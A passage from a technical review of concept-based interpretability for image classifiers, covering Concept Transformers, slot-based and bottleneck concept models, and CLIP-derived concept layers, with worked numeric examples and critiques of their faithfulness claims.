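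| Long tail | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The class scores are 0.8 for "crow" and 0.5 for "gull", so the model predicts "crow" with a probability of about 0.57. If we set only the relevance score of "black wing" to zero, the class scores become 0 and 0.5, and the probability of "crow" falls to about 0.38.

"White belly" has the highest relevance score, and it is evidence for "gull". Setting this score to zero would raise the probability of "crow" to 0.69. A list of concepts ranked by γ would therefore put the main evidence against the prediction at the top. In their bird examples, Rigotti and colleagues likewise highlight the concepts with the highest attention scores as the most relevant. The products in the last column would explain the prediction better and take almost no extra computation.

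### Two modules for birds, and a loss for attention

Some bird concepts, like "black wing", refer to a part of the image, while others, like a perching shape, describe the whole bird. For CUB, Rigotti and colleagues use one Concept Transformer for each kind. The spatial module takes the patch tokens as queries. The global module takes only the class token, so γ_c is the attention weight itself, with no averaging. According to the paper's text, the model averages the class scores of the two modules, but the code in the appendix adds them. Adding makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the ranking of the species, and each concept's contribution remains a separate term.

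Nothing so far ties a particular concept token to black wings. The connection comes from a second term in the training loss:

L = L_cls + λ‖A − H‖²

L_cls is the usual classification loss. H is a table of the same shape as A and contains the target attention from the annotations, and ‖A − H‖² is the sum of squared differences over all entries. If the first patch in the example shows a black wing and the second a white belly, the two rows of H are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared differences sum to 0.14 for the first row and 0.06 for the second, so with λ = 2 the attention term adds 0.4 to the loss. Training reduces this term by changing both the backbone and the module. With λ = 0, training uses only the classification loss.

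On CUB, the positions come from the annotated part locations. Rigotti and colleagues kept a concept for a species if it was present in at least 45% of that species' photographs, then dropped concepts that remained for fewer than nine species. This left 108 concepts, close to the 112 that Koh and colleagues used.

The annotations don't always fit into a table whose rows sum to 1. A patch that shows two concepts needs a target such as 0.5 for each. A patch of empty sky has no correct target, because its weights must sum to 1 even though it shows none of the concepts. If half of the patches show only sky, those patches contribute half of the total relevance in the spatial module.

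### Proposition 1

Let i_c be the class for which concept c has its largest weight, and assume that no other class ties with it. Rigotti and colleagues call this the concept's preferred output. Their Proposition 1 makes two claims:

- Setting γ_c to zero from outside lowers the probability of i_c.
- The correlation between γ_c and the probability of i_c is strictly positive.

A short proof of the first claim starts from the softmax, written upside down. With s_j for the score of class j,

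1 / Pr(i_c) = 1 + Σ_{j ≠ i_c} exp(s_j − s_{i_c})

Setting γ_c to zero subtracts γ_c β_cj from every score s_j, so each difference s_j − s_{i_c} grows by γ_c (β_{c,i_c} − β_cj). This amount is positive because softmax weights are never zero and i_c has the largest weight by definition. Every term in the sum grows, so the probability of i_c falls.

The claim is correct, but it concerns the concept's preferred class, not the class the model predicts. Each concept has only one preferred class, so with 108 concepts and 200 species, at least 92 species are not the preferred class of any concept. When the model predicts one of those species, the proposition guarantees nothing about the concepts that contributed to the prediction. For example, if "black wing" has a weight of 2.0 for "crow" and 2.1 for "raven", and the model predicts "crow" with "raven" as the only serious rival, removing "black wing"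 would make the model slightly more confident in "crow".

Rigotti and colleagues derive the second claim from the same inequality, which shows that raising γ_c raises the probability of i_c if all the other relevance scores stay fixed. But two images can't differ in only one relevance score, because the scores always sum to 1, so if one is higher, another has to be lower. In the next example, "black wing" has a weight of 1 for "crow", "thick bill" has a weight of 3, and all other weights are zero.

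| | γ black wing | γ thick bill | γ other | Probability of "crow" | With γ black wing set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Photograph B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Removing "black wing" lowers the probability in both photographs, as the first claim requires. Yet "crow" is more probable in the photograph where "black wing" scores lower, so the correlation over these two images is −1. More generally, let m_c be the difference between concept c's weights for the two classes. Moving a share δ from concept c′ to concept c changes the log-odds by δ(m_c − m_c′), so the log-odds fall whenever c′ was the stronger evidence. The second claim is therefore false across a collection of images, and true only if someone varies one score by hand and holds the others fixed.

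Rigotti and colleagues use the second claim to argue that the module meets technical definitions of faithfulness, such as the one in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Their test removes the features of an input one at a time, records how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlates the drops with the relevance scores. In the crow-and-gull example, the scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the drops are 0.20, −0.12 and 0. The correlation is about −0.09, so a Concept Transformer can fail the test even though every number in it is exact. If we use each concept's contribution to "crow" minus its contribution to "gull" as the relevance score, the correlation is almost exactly 1.

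Later work has relied on the proposition without revisiting it. Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, cite it as the reason their own cross-attention layer is faithful by design.

### Concepts share a fixed total

The relevance scores sum to 1, so γ_c measures a concept's share of the attention, not how clearly the concept is present. This makes it risky to compare a concept's score between images. In one of the datasets that Rigotti and colleagues used, objects have between 2 and 43 labeled attributes. If the model spreads its attention evenly over the attributes that are present, "shiny" gets 0.5 on an object with two attributes and about 0.02 on an object with 43, however shiny both are.

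The model also doesn't accumulate evidence across concepts. The class score is a weighted average of the β_ci, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If "black wing" and "black bill" both have a weight of 3 for "crow", an image scores 3 whether the model attends to both equally or to the wing alone. In the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, each concept has its own independent score, so the second concept would add to the first, as a birdwatcher would probably expect.

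The fixed total also affects what "removing a concept" means. The guarantee in Proposition 1 covers only removal by setting γ_c to zero, which leaves the remaining scores with a sum below 1, a state that no image can produce. A concept can also be removed by taking its token out before the softmax, which then divides the concept's weight among the others. When "black wing" is removed this way from photograph A, treated as a single patch, the scores of "thick bill" and the remaining concept go from 0.2 to 0.5 each. The probability of "crow" rises from 0.77 to 0.82, although "black wing" was evidence for "crow".

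### Several attention heads

The derivation assumes one attention head, for simplicity, while the experiments use several. Each head h then has its own relevance scores and weights, and the class score becomes

score_i = Σ_h Σ_c γ_c^h β_ci^h

The printed code returns an attention map averaged over the heads, and that average doesn't determine the score. Suppose "black wing" has a weight of 0 for "crow" in the first head and 3 in the second. One image has relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for this concept in the two heads, and another has 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged map shows 0.5 for both images, but the concept adds 0.6 to the first image's "crow" score and 2.4 to the second's.

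The exact contribution can still be computed by multiplying scores and weights within each head and adding the products. Proposition 1 also holds in a modified form if we remove the concept from all heads and define its preferred class by the summed contribution, though that class can then change from one image to the next. The classifier uses information that the averaged map leaves out, so it bypasses the displayed scores to a small extent.

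### What the relevance scores depend on

The proof takes the relevance scores as given and does not cover how the model computes them. The patch tokens used as queries have already exchanged information across the whole image. A model could therefore recognize a crow by its head, pass that information to the token at the wing, and have that token attend to "black wing" because crows have black wings. The score would be right for nearly every crow, the attention would fall on the wing, and Proposition 1 would hold, even though the wing's color had no influence on the score.

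The attention loss does not prevent this, because it rewards the wing token for attending to the right concept, whatever information the token uses. Rigotti and colleagues fairly credit the loss with "plausibility by construction", since it trains the model to produce attention that a person would expect. A map that agrees with the annotations is therefore weak evidence about what the model relied on. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues have since found that class information enters the concept scores of bottleneck models mainly through non-local features. Other designers have extended the exact accounting back to the image. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), for example, makes each concept score a sum of pixel contributions.

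The proof of Proposition 1 doesn't use the concept names either. It holds for any weights, including random ones, and would still hold if someone shuffled the labels on the concept tokens. With λ = 0, swapping two names doesn't change the training loss. For example, a model could classify digits as even or odd using ten concept tokens named after the digits. Trained without the attention loss, it could attend to "7" for every odd digit and to "2" for every even one. The explanation "odd, because it is a 7" would then satisfy Proposition 1 for a picture of a 3. The relation between a token and its name comes entirely from H, and only measurements can show how well the model learned it.

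### Results on digits, birds and objects

Rigotti and colleagues tested a small hybrid of convolutional network and transformer on this digit task, using the ten digits as global concepts. With 7,000 training images, the model reached 99% accuracy with or without the attention loss. With 100 to 500 images, the loss improved accuracy by around 5%. The explanations can also help make sense of errors. In one case, the model labeled an 8 as odd, and its attention was highest on "9", with some on "8". The handwritten digit does look a little like a 9.

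A year later, Hong and colleagues trained a Concept Transformer on a harder task of the same kind. It sorted the photographs of CIFAR100, a standard dataset of small images, into 20 broad categories, with the 100 finer classes as concepts. The model predicted the right category for 92.1% of the test images, but the concept with the most attention was right for only 73.3%. So for at least 18.8% of the images, the model predicted the right category while attending most to a wrong concept, as when it correctly labeled a boy as "people" but attended most to "baby". Such an explanation may well be faithful. The weights of "baby" and "boy" for "people" can be almost the same, so the classification loss does little to train the model to tell them apart.

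The paper is inconsistent about how much concept labels improve accuracy on CUB with a vision transformer backbone. The introduction gives an improvement of 8–9% and the results section gives 8.2 points, but the results table lists 76.9% without concept labels and 88.0% with them, a difference of 11.1 points. Hong and colleagues later ran the model and got 75.4% and 86.4%, a difference of 11.0 points, so the table is probably right and the text out of date.

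Both figures are weaker evidence for the value of concepts than they seem, because they compare two Concept Transformers, and the one without concept labels is a weak classifier. On 200 ImageNet classes, where no concept labels exist, Hong and colleagues measured 27.0% accuracy for the module on a small vision transformer and 83.3% for the same backbone with an ordinary classifier. An ordinary vision transformer would be a fairer baseline for CUB, but the baselines in Rigotti and colleagues' table are all convolutional models, with at most 86.5%. Sinha and colleagues made the fairer comparison in 2025 and found a gain of just 1.5 points. Much of the 11-point gain probably comes from undoing the loss of accuracy that the module causes when nothing guides its attention.

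The third dataset, aPY, has 14,350 cropped pictures of everyday objects in 32 classes, with 64 global attributes such as "wheel" and "furry". Rigotti and colleagues varied λ and measured accuracy on the full dataset and on aPascal, the larger of its two parts.

| λ | Mismatch between attention and labels | Accuracy on aPY | Accuracy on aPascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 60.1% | 85.1% |
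| 1 | 0.086 | 61.3% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 61.5% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 61.2% | 85.4% |

The mismatch falls by a factor of four, though the text describes the drop as about one order of magnitude. The model can learn the labeled attributes with hardly any change in accuracy, which is useful for anyone who wants to display them. But it classifies just as well when its attention has little to do with the attributes, so high accuracy on these images doesn't show that it needs them. The backbone affects accuracy far more. Sinha and colleagues measured about 81% for the same kind of module with larger vision transformers.

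Individual aPY examples are more encouraging. For a car, the model attended to "wheel", "door" and "shiny", which were correct but missing from the annotations. When it misclassified a bottle as a person, it attended to "head", "torso", "skin" and "cloth". These concepts make the error easy for a human to catch, but they don't explain why the model attended to "torso" for a bottle.

### An insertion test and a recolored bird

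Two further experiments on CUB test faithfulness directly. The first is an insertion test, the reverse of the deletion test. Rigotti and colleagues ranked the patches of each photograph by the highest attention weight each patch gave to any concept, then added them one by one until the model recognized the bird. The chance of recognition reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when they added patches in random order.

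So the attention picks out patches that the classifier can use. But the ranking ignores which concept received the attention, so the curve would look the same if all the concept names were wrong. The attention loss had also trained the model to link patches on the bird to its labeled parts, and any order that starts with the bird should beat one that includes background at random. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports that a different concept model on CUB did almost as well on deletion and insertion when patches were ranked by its attention alone as when they were ranked by full contributions, which indicates that such tests mainly check whether a model selects the right regions.

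In the second experiment, Rigotti and colleagues recolored a red cardinal blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other concepts, and the predicted species changed from cardinal to indigo bunting. The concept scores and the class evidently both respond to color. But the recoloring covered more than the forehead, so the result can't show that the forehead score depends on the forehead. Testing that would require recoloring only the forehead, or everything except the forehead, for many birds.

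## Concept tokens that are discovered, scale-aware or placed inside the encoder

The Concept Transformer needs annotations to give its concept tokens a meaning, works with patches of one size, and runs only after the backbone. Some later designs learn concepts from class labels alone, one adds features at several scales, and others place the concept tokens inside the transformer. Each change also alters the path from the concepts to the class, which determines what we can learn about the prediction from an explanation.

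### Slot attention

Without concept labels, nothing in the training tells a concept token which part of an image to respond to. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, developed a method for a similar problem, finding objects in images without labels. It uses slots, which are vectors that start with no particular content and fill up with the content of one region over several rounds. With the slots as the rows of S and the patch tokens as the rows of E, each round computes

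A = softmax over slots of q(S) k(E)ᵀ/√d
U = Ā v(E), where Ā is A with each row divided by its sum
S ← GRU(S, U)

Here q, k and v produce queries, keys and values, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that controls how much of each old slot vector to keep. Because the softmax runs over the slots, the weights on each patch sum to 1. A slot can therefore gain weight on a patch only if other slots lose it, an effect known as competition.

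| | Wing patch | Tail patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, weight after the softmax | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Slot 2, weight after the softmax | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Slot 1, share of its update | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Slot 2, share of its update | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In this example, slot 1's update comes mostly from the wing and tail patches. In the next round, its query will be more similar to those patches, so its weight on them tends to rise, while slot 2 shifts toward the sky patches.

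Dividing by the row sum gives even a slot that matched almost nothing a full-sized update. For example, weights of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A slot's content is therefore no evidence that the image contains the slot's usual concept.

### Concept-Centric Transformers

Hong and colleagues replaced the fixed concept tokens of the Concept Transformer with slots. The patches attend to the finished slots, and the class score is again the sum of each concept's relevance score γ times its class weight β. (The printed formula normalizes this second set of attention weights over the patches. That would give every slot the same relevance score in every image, so it is probably a misprint.)

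The weights β are no longer fixed. They come from the slots, which come from the image, so each image has its own table of weights. This is easy to miss because the paper's notation marks γ as a function of the image but not β. The contributions γβ still add up exactly to the class score, but slot 7 may support "crow" in one image and "gull" in the next.

The model can therefore put class information into the slots' contents, where the relevance scores don't show it. With a single slot, for instance, γ would be 1 for every image, so the explanation would never change and the class would depend entirely on the slot's contents.

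This freedom probably explains much of the design's accuracy. On the 200 ImageNet classes where the Concept Transformer reached 27.0%, the slot version reached up to 83.7% with the same backbone, about as accurate as an ordinary classifier. The best version used a variant of slot attention from *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022).

To make the explanations shorter, Hong and colleagues added a sparsity loss, the average of −a log a over all attention weights a between patches and slots. A patch that divides its weight evenly between two slots contributes an entropy of 0.69, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.33, and one with all its weight on a single slot contributes zero. But the loss is also zero when every patch puts all its weight on the same slot, which is as uninformative as having only one slot. The published settings for the ImageNet run give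 this loss a weight of zero, so the 83.7% doesn't depend on it.

The slots can also learn from concept labels through the Concept Transformer's attention loss. On CIFAR100, Hong and colleagues raised the share of images with the right top concept from 73.3% to 83.4%. The model still predicted the right category with a wrong top concept for at least 9.6% of the images, about half the Concept Transformer's lower bound. On CUB, their best model reached 91.2% accuracy with concept labels and 90.9% without, a difference within the margin of error. An accuracy of 91% is therefore not evidence that the slots represent the labeled bird parts.

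### BotCL and its narrower path to the class

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, also learned concepts without concept labels, but gave the classifier much less to work with. Their model, BotCL, borrows its attention from the slot literature without the update loop. Each concept has a learned vector that is the same for every image and attends once to the features of a ResNet. The model adds up the attention over all positions and squeezes the sum into a single number between 0 and 1:

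t = tanh(Σ attention)

A linear layer computes the class scores from these numbers alone. The concept vectors also gather information from the image, which helps with training but never reaches the classifier, so BotCL has no counterpart to the changing β. With 50 concepts, BotCL reached 74.0% on CUB and 79.5% on 200 ImageNet classes, slightly above a linear classifier on the same backbone (73.1% and 78.6%), but it fell behind the linear classifier when there were more than 200 classes.

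The concept scores still encode a concept's area in the image as well as its presence. If the attention to a beak adds up to 0.5 in a distant shot and 2 in a close-up, the scores are 0.46 and 0.96. An extra loss term pushes the scores toward 0 or 1. When the team increased its weight, accuracy fell, which they attribute to losing information such as area. This is mild leakage, since some of the accuracy came from something other than whether the concept was present.

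BotCL's contrastive loss may further weaken the link between concepts and visible properties. It rewards similar concept scores for two images of the same class and dissimilar scores for images of different classes. This raised accuracy considerably on CUB, but it also trains the scores to act as a code for the species, and eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough to give each of 200 species its own code. *DDxBasis* (2026), a medical model that runs slot attention at every layer of a frozen encoder, includes a penalty that keeps a concept from serving only one class. The penalty rules out the simplest code, one concept per class, but not codes that combine several concepts.

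### Naming what a slot has learned

A concept found without labels has a number instead of a name. To name it, people look at the images that score highest for it and describe what their attention maps have in common. Some of Hong and colleagues' slots are easy to name, such as one for the beak and upper body. Others are harder to name, such as one that covers the beak, eyes and tail. On ImageNet, one slot traces the outline of hens by marking the background around them, so it's unclear whether to call it "hen" or "background".

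Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether each concept covers a single shape, using artificial images in which five shapes determine the labels and ten others are distractions. With 15 concepts, BotCL's accuracy was 99.8%, but its concepts scored only 0.744 for purity, where 1 means that each concept covers a single shape. Simple clustering of the backbone's features gave much purer concepts (0.978) but an accuracy of 74.7%. A concept can work well for classification but have no short name because it covers two shapes.

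They also ran a naming study on CUB. For each concept, thirty people saw the attention maps and chose phrases from a list, or "None of them".

| Source of the marked regions | Answers that chose a phrase | Pairs of people who agreed | Similarity of answers across concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual annotation | 0.874 + 0.075 = 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
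| Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

The first figure for manual annotation is BotCL's score plus the gap between BotCL and manual annotation. BotCL comes close to the manual regions on this measure and on agreement. But in the last column it is nearer to the random scribbles, which means that people often used the same phrases for different concepts.

The study measures plausibility, because a phrase such as "yellow head" describes where the map is bright and not what the score responds to. A single slot can hold a wing's color, texture and shape at once, so *DiCo* (2026), a model for finding people in photographs, splits each slot into separate factors.

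Starting from words doesn't solve the problem either. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) chooses the names first, then looks for matching directions in a trained network's features. On the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, the named concepts reconstructed the features well (0.98), but their maps were poorly localized and the score for deleting concepts was close to zero (0.02). According to the paper, the model predicts from the class token, which a decomposition of the patch tokens doesn't cover.

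The chosen number of concepts also affects the names. BotCL needs this number set anew for each dataset, and its training tends to fail when the number is large. *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the fixed number of slots, and *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* relies on pretrained models to find the objects.

### Features at several scales

ViT-B/16 uses the same patch size for distant and close-up birds, so a beak may fill only part of one patch or cover dozens. Sinha and colleagues designed ASCENT-ViT to supply information about scale to the concept attention.

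A small convolutional network processes the image separately and delivers three grids of features, at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, these have 784, 196 and 49 positions, or 1,029 in all. (The paper prints sizes of 1,024, 196 and 16, which don't add up to its own total of 1,029.)

Each patch token then draws on this pyramid through deformable attention. Ordinary attention would compare the patch with all 1,029 positions. Deformable attention instead predicts a few sampling points for each patch, as offsets from the patch's own location, and takes a weighted average of the features there. With four points on each grid, one attention head uses 12 feature vectors per patch. The module adds the result D to the patch token z:

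z_new = norm(z + ψ · I · D)

The vector I is learned and starts at 0.01, so the pyramid contributes very little at first. The strength ψ is set by hand. The concept attention that follows works as in the Concept Transformer.

Sinha and colleagues added the parts one at a time to ViT-Base and measured accuracy on CUB in a single run.

| Model | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| ViT-Base alone | 82.91% |
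| With concept attention | 84.41% |
| With concept attention and the pyramid | 85.17% |
| Full module, with deformable attention | 85.73% |

On CUB, the scale features still gave a gain of 1.3 points when the team averaged three runs. On AWA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the single run improved from 62.1% to 63.4% with the scale features, but the three-run averages were 62.3% both with and without them.

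The benefit also depends on the backbone. The next table compares concept attention alone with the full module on CUB. Region overlap is the share of annotated concept pixels that the attention map marks.

| Backbone | Accuracy, attention only | Accuracy, full module | Overlap, attention only | Overlap, full module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 84.41% | 85.71% | 82.25% | 83.93% |
| ViT-Large | 86.31% | 87.26% | 83.55% | 87.21% |
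| Swin | 85.71% | 85.74% | 82.28% | 83.41% |

Swin gained almost no accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to its design already capturing scale much as a convolutional network does. Their other results only partly support this explanation. DeiT-Base, which has a similar architecture to ViT-Base but was trained differently, gained just 0.15 points, while two convolutional networks gained about 0.5 points each. If missing scale information were the main problem, we would expect DeiT-Base to gain more than the convolutional networks.

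The overlap score measures how many of the annotated pixels a map covers but doesn't penalize wrongly marked pixels, so a map that covered the whole photograph would score 100%. Since the attention loss trains the model on such annotations, a higher score shows better localization and probably more plausible maps, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The scale features may even weaken the connection between a map and its evidence, because the sampling points for a highlighted patch can lie outside it, and each feature on the coarsest grid summarizes a much larger area.

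A direct test would change the concept scores or the image and check whether the predicted class changes. Sinha and colleagues corrected concepts in misclassified images, and ASCENT-ViT then classified more of these images correctly than a concept bottleneck model or concept attention alone. They could correct only global concepts, such as overall body shape, and not spatial concepts, such as the wing color in the earlier examples.

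### Concept tokens inside the encoder

The designs described so far add concepts after the backbone has processed the image. *ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) instead adds them in the transformer's last layers. The model predicts which concepts a medical image shows, such as the colors in a skin lesion, and marks where each one is.

The layers form three groups. In the first, patch tokens attend only to one another. In the second, text concept tokens collect information from the patches. These tokens start as ChatGPT-written descriptions encoded by a medical language encoder. In the third, visual concept tokens, which start from learned vectors, do the same. Neither kind of concept token sends information back to the patches, so one concept cannot influence another by changing them. But each patch token already contains information from the whole image by the time a concept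 token attends to it.

The model computes three scores for each concept. Two are the averages of the numbers in the concept's visual token and in its text token. The third uses the patch tokens instead. A convolutional layer turns them into one map per concept, and the score is the map's highest value. The model averages the three scores and converts the result to a probability. If the visual and text tokens give −2 and −1 and the patch map gives 6, the average is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so the model reports the concept as present even though both token scores are negative.

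The displayed map adds the attention of the two tokens, multiplies the sum by the patch map, and spreads the result using the attention between patches. It therefore shows more of the calculation than a single attention row would, but it does not weight its parts in the same proportions as the three scores in the prediction.

Training requires only a list of the concepts in each image, not outlines or diagnoses. A separate loss keeps the concept tokens different from one another, so that they attend to different regions. This suits colors, because each point on the skin has one color. It would suit bird attributes less well, because "black wing" and "pointed wing" should mark the same place.

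The full model, which includes text tokens, localized concepts better than the visual-token-only version on five of six datasets, but its F1 score, a standard measure of correct detection, was lower on five of six. On artificial skin images, the full model detected the six colors almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.7%, but its maps located them much less accurately, with a Dice score of 65.1%. The Dice score measures overlap and penalizes both missed and extra pixels.

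Patrício and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the concept predictions. Their full model scored 0.39, where lower is better, against 0.53 for MCTformer+, an earlier transformer with one token per class. This is some evidence that the maps mark what the concept scores depend on. But they tested only concepts the model had predicted correctly, so the result is little evidence of how well the maps explain its mistakes.

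ViConEx-Med is intended for triage, with a clinician drawing the conclusion from the concepts. Because it does not predict a diagnosis, it cannot bypass the concepts to reach one, but experiments on it also cannot show whether a classifier would use the concepts faithfully.

### Concept prompts across several layers

Visual prompt tuning adapts a pretrained transformer by adding learned tokens, called prompts, while most of the network stays frozen. Ordinary prompts have no evident meaning. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IVPT, a method that ties prompts to image regions.

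At each of the last four layers, IVPT compares every patch token with a set of learned prototypes and assigns the patch to the closest one, with a small adjustment for position. The patches assigned to a prototype form a region, and the weighted average of their tokens becomes a prompt. The four layers have 17, 14, 11 and 8 prototypes, so the regions grow from layer to layer. IVPT then groups the prompts into four before they enter the next transformer layer, where they can exchange information with all patches.

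After the last layer, four prototypes pool four regions, and a separate classifier turns each pooled vector into scores for all 200 bird species. The prediction is the average of the four:

score = ¼ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

This shows exactly how much each region vector contributed. It doesn't make the contribution local, because the final patch tokens carry information from across the image. Each region also passes on a whole vector rather than just a concept score, so a "legs" region can pass its classifier much more information than whether legs are present.

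IVPT learns from class labels and general rules about regions, for example that they should be connected and follow the object when the image rotates. On CUB with a DINOv2 backbone, using four layers instead of one raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.8%. The consistency score, which measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs, rose from 62.5 to 75.3. With a fifth layer it fell to 66.6, perhaps because earlier features correspond less clearly to parts. Using ten prototypes in each of the four layers gave almost the same consistency, 75.6, so the gain doesn't come from reducing the number of prototypes across layers. That reduction did improve stability under small changes to the image, from 71.2 to 75.9.

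Twenty people described 100 regions from CUB in their own words, and 97.5% of the descriptions matched the prototypes' intended meanings. That figure is hard to interpret, because a prototype learned without concept labels has no intended meaning until someone looks at its regions and supplies one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also report that a prototype for legs often responded to a textured branch, and one for sharks responded to water. The region maps make such errors visible, which is useful for debugging, but a name like "legs" only describes what the prototype typically responds to.

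### Labels, names and the path to the class

| Design | Labels for training | Where the names come from | What lies between concept and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | Classes | People, after training | One linear layer on the concept scores |
| Concept-Centric Transformer without concept labels | Classes | People, after training | Relevance scores times weights that change with the image |
| ASCENT-ViT | Classes and concepts, with positions for spatial concepts | Annotations | Relevance scores times fixed weights |
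| ViConEx-Med | Concepts | Annotations and written descriptions | No class prediction |
| IVPT | Classes | People, after training | A classifier for each region vector, then an average |

ASCENT-ViT is the only one of these designs that both takes its concept names from annotations and maps concepts to classes in a simple, fixed way, but it needs the most labels. BotCL's mapping is just as simple, but readers have to work out what each concept means. The Concept-Centric Transformer and IVPT pass more information to the class prediction, so a short list of concept names leaves out more of what determined the result.

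Restricting a classifier to concept scores need not reduce its accuracy much. BotCL matched an ordinary classifier on up to 200 classes, and *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* tests this more directly on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on backgrounds that can mislead a classifier. The original model used unrestricted image features to set the attention on each image segment, so information could bypass the concept scores. A variant that computed this attention from the learned concept scores alone was no less accurate than the original, reaching 85.4% on average and 72.2% on the hardest group.

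## Concept bottleneck layers built on transformer features

Designs with concept tokens train those tokens as part of the network. An approach that takes less compute leaves a pretrained transformer unchanged and adds a layer that turns its features into concept scores. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores, as in the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues.

A concept bottleneck layer uses a direction in feature space for each concept. If f is the image's feature vector and w is the direction for "black wing", the concept score is the dot product w·f. Designers can learn w from labeled photographs or take it from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The text vector for "black wing" can therefore serve as w, and the concept score is then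 the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors. This method requires no concept labels, but it works directly only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder.

### The label-free method

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP as a teacher instead, so that the backbone can be any network. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts. For each class, it lists the features that matter most for recognizing it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters delete phrases of more than 30 characters, near-copies of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.
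2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
3. Training finds a matrix W_c that turns the backbone's features f(x) into concept scores W_c f(x). For each concept, the scores across all training images should rise and fall with CLIP's scores.
4. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. Each class keeps only 25 to 35 nonzero weights, so a person can read them.

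For each concept, the third step compares the new layer's scores q with CLIP's scores p across images. It rescales both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry, and takes the cosine similarity. Cubing gives more weight to images with extreme scores. An image 2 standard deviations above the mean in both sets adds 64 to the dot product, while one 0.5 above adds about 0.016. The method drops any concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45. This removes concepts that the backbone can't reproduce, but a concept that CLIP gets wrong can still pass because the method only checks agreement with CLIP.

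Oikarinen and colleagues used convolutional backbones. On CUB, their model reached 74.3% accuracy with 211 concepts, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet it reached 72.0% with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1%.

The bottleneck can be wider than its input. The ImageNet backbone outputs 2,048 features, and the concept layer has more than twice as many outputs. Both steps after the backbone are linear, so with W_F for the final layer, the class scores are W_F W_c f(x), and the two matrices can be multiplied into one. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, conclude that such a model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the features. Theirs stayed above 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even with random strings as concepts. The limit on nonzero weights is the only obstacle to the model acting as an ordinary linear classifier.

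*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) also objects that the method works at a single level of abstraction, so a broad category such as "animal" appears in the same list as a detail such as beak color.

### A vocabulary of common words

Language models also generate concepts that no photograph can show. For the brambling, a small finch, one earlier method based on GPT-3 used the concept "found in woods and forests across Europe and Asia". *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the language model with a list of common English words. It combined adjectives and nouns into phrases such as "black head", and added some longer phrases with words like "made of".

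To find out which phrases describe visible things, the method collected unlabeled images that resemble each class. CLIP picked the five phrases closest to each image, and the method kept those picked most often. For the brambling, the top three were "black head", "brown back" and "common bird".

The concept scores are CLIP similarities rather than scores computed with a learned matrix W_c. The final layer applies a softmax to each class's weights, so a class score is a weighted average of the concept scores, and no concept can count directly against a class. For example, "white belly" can raise the score for "gull" but can't lower the score for "crow".

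With CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the backbone, V2C-CBM reached 83.0% on CUB and 84.1% on ImageNet. A linear classifier on the same features reached 84.5% and 83.9%.

He and colleagues also used photographs of 101 dishes to test whether the vocabulary matters. When they removed every word that can describe food, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7% with one labeled photograph per dish, but only from 92.8% to 86.3% with all the training data. Food words alone gave 92.4%, slightly less than the full list, and the researchers conclude that their method can find the relevant concepts in a large vocabulary. The 86.3% is less reassuring, because a model that recognizes most dishes without food words must be relying on similarities to words that don't describe the food.

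Common words can also be near-synonyms of the class name, in which case they explain little about the prediction. The method removes concepts that contain a class name, yet the top concept for the ImageNet class "ice bear" was "white bear".

### Discovering features first and naming them later

Both methods start with words and hope that the backbone can detect them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They first looked for features that CLIP already uses, with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites CLIP's image vector a as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original vector:

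h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a)
â = W_Dᵀ h

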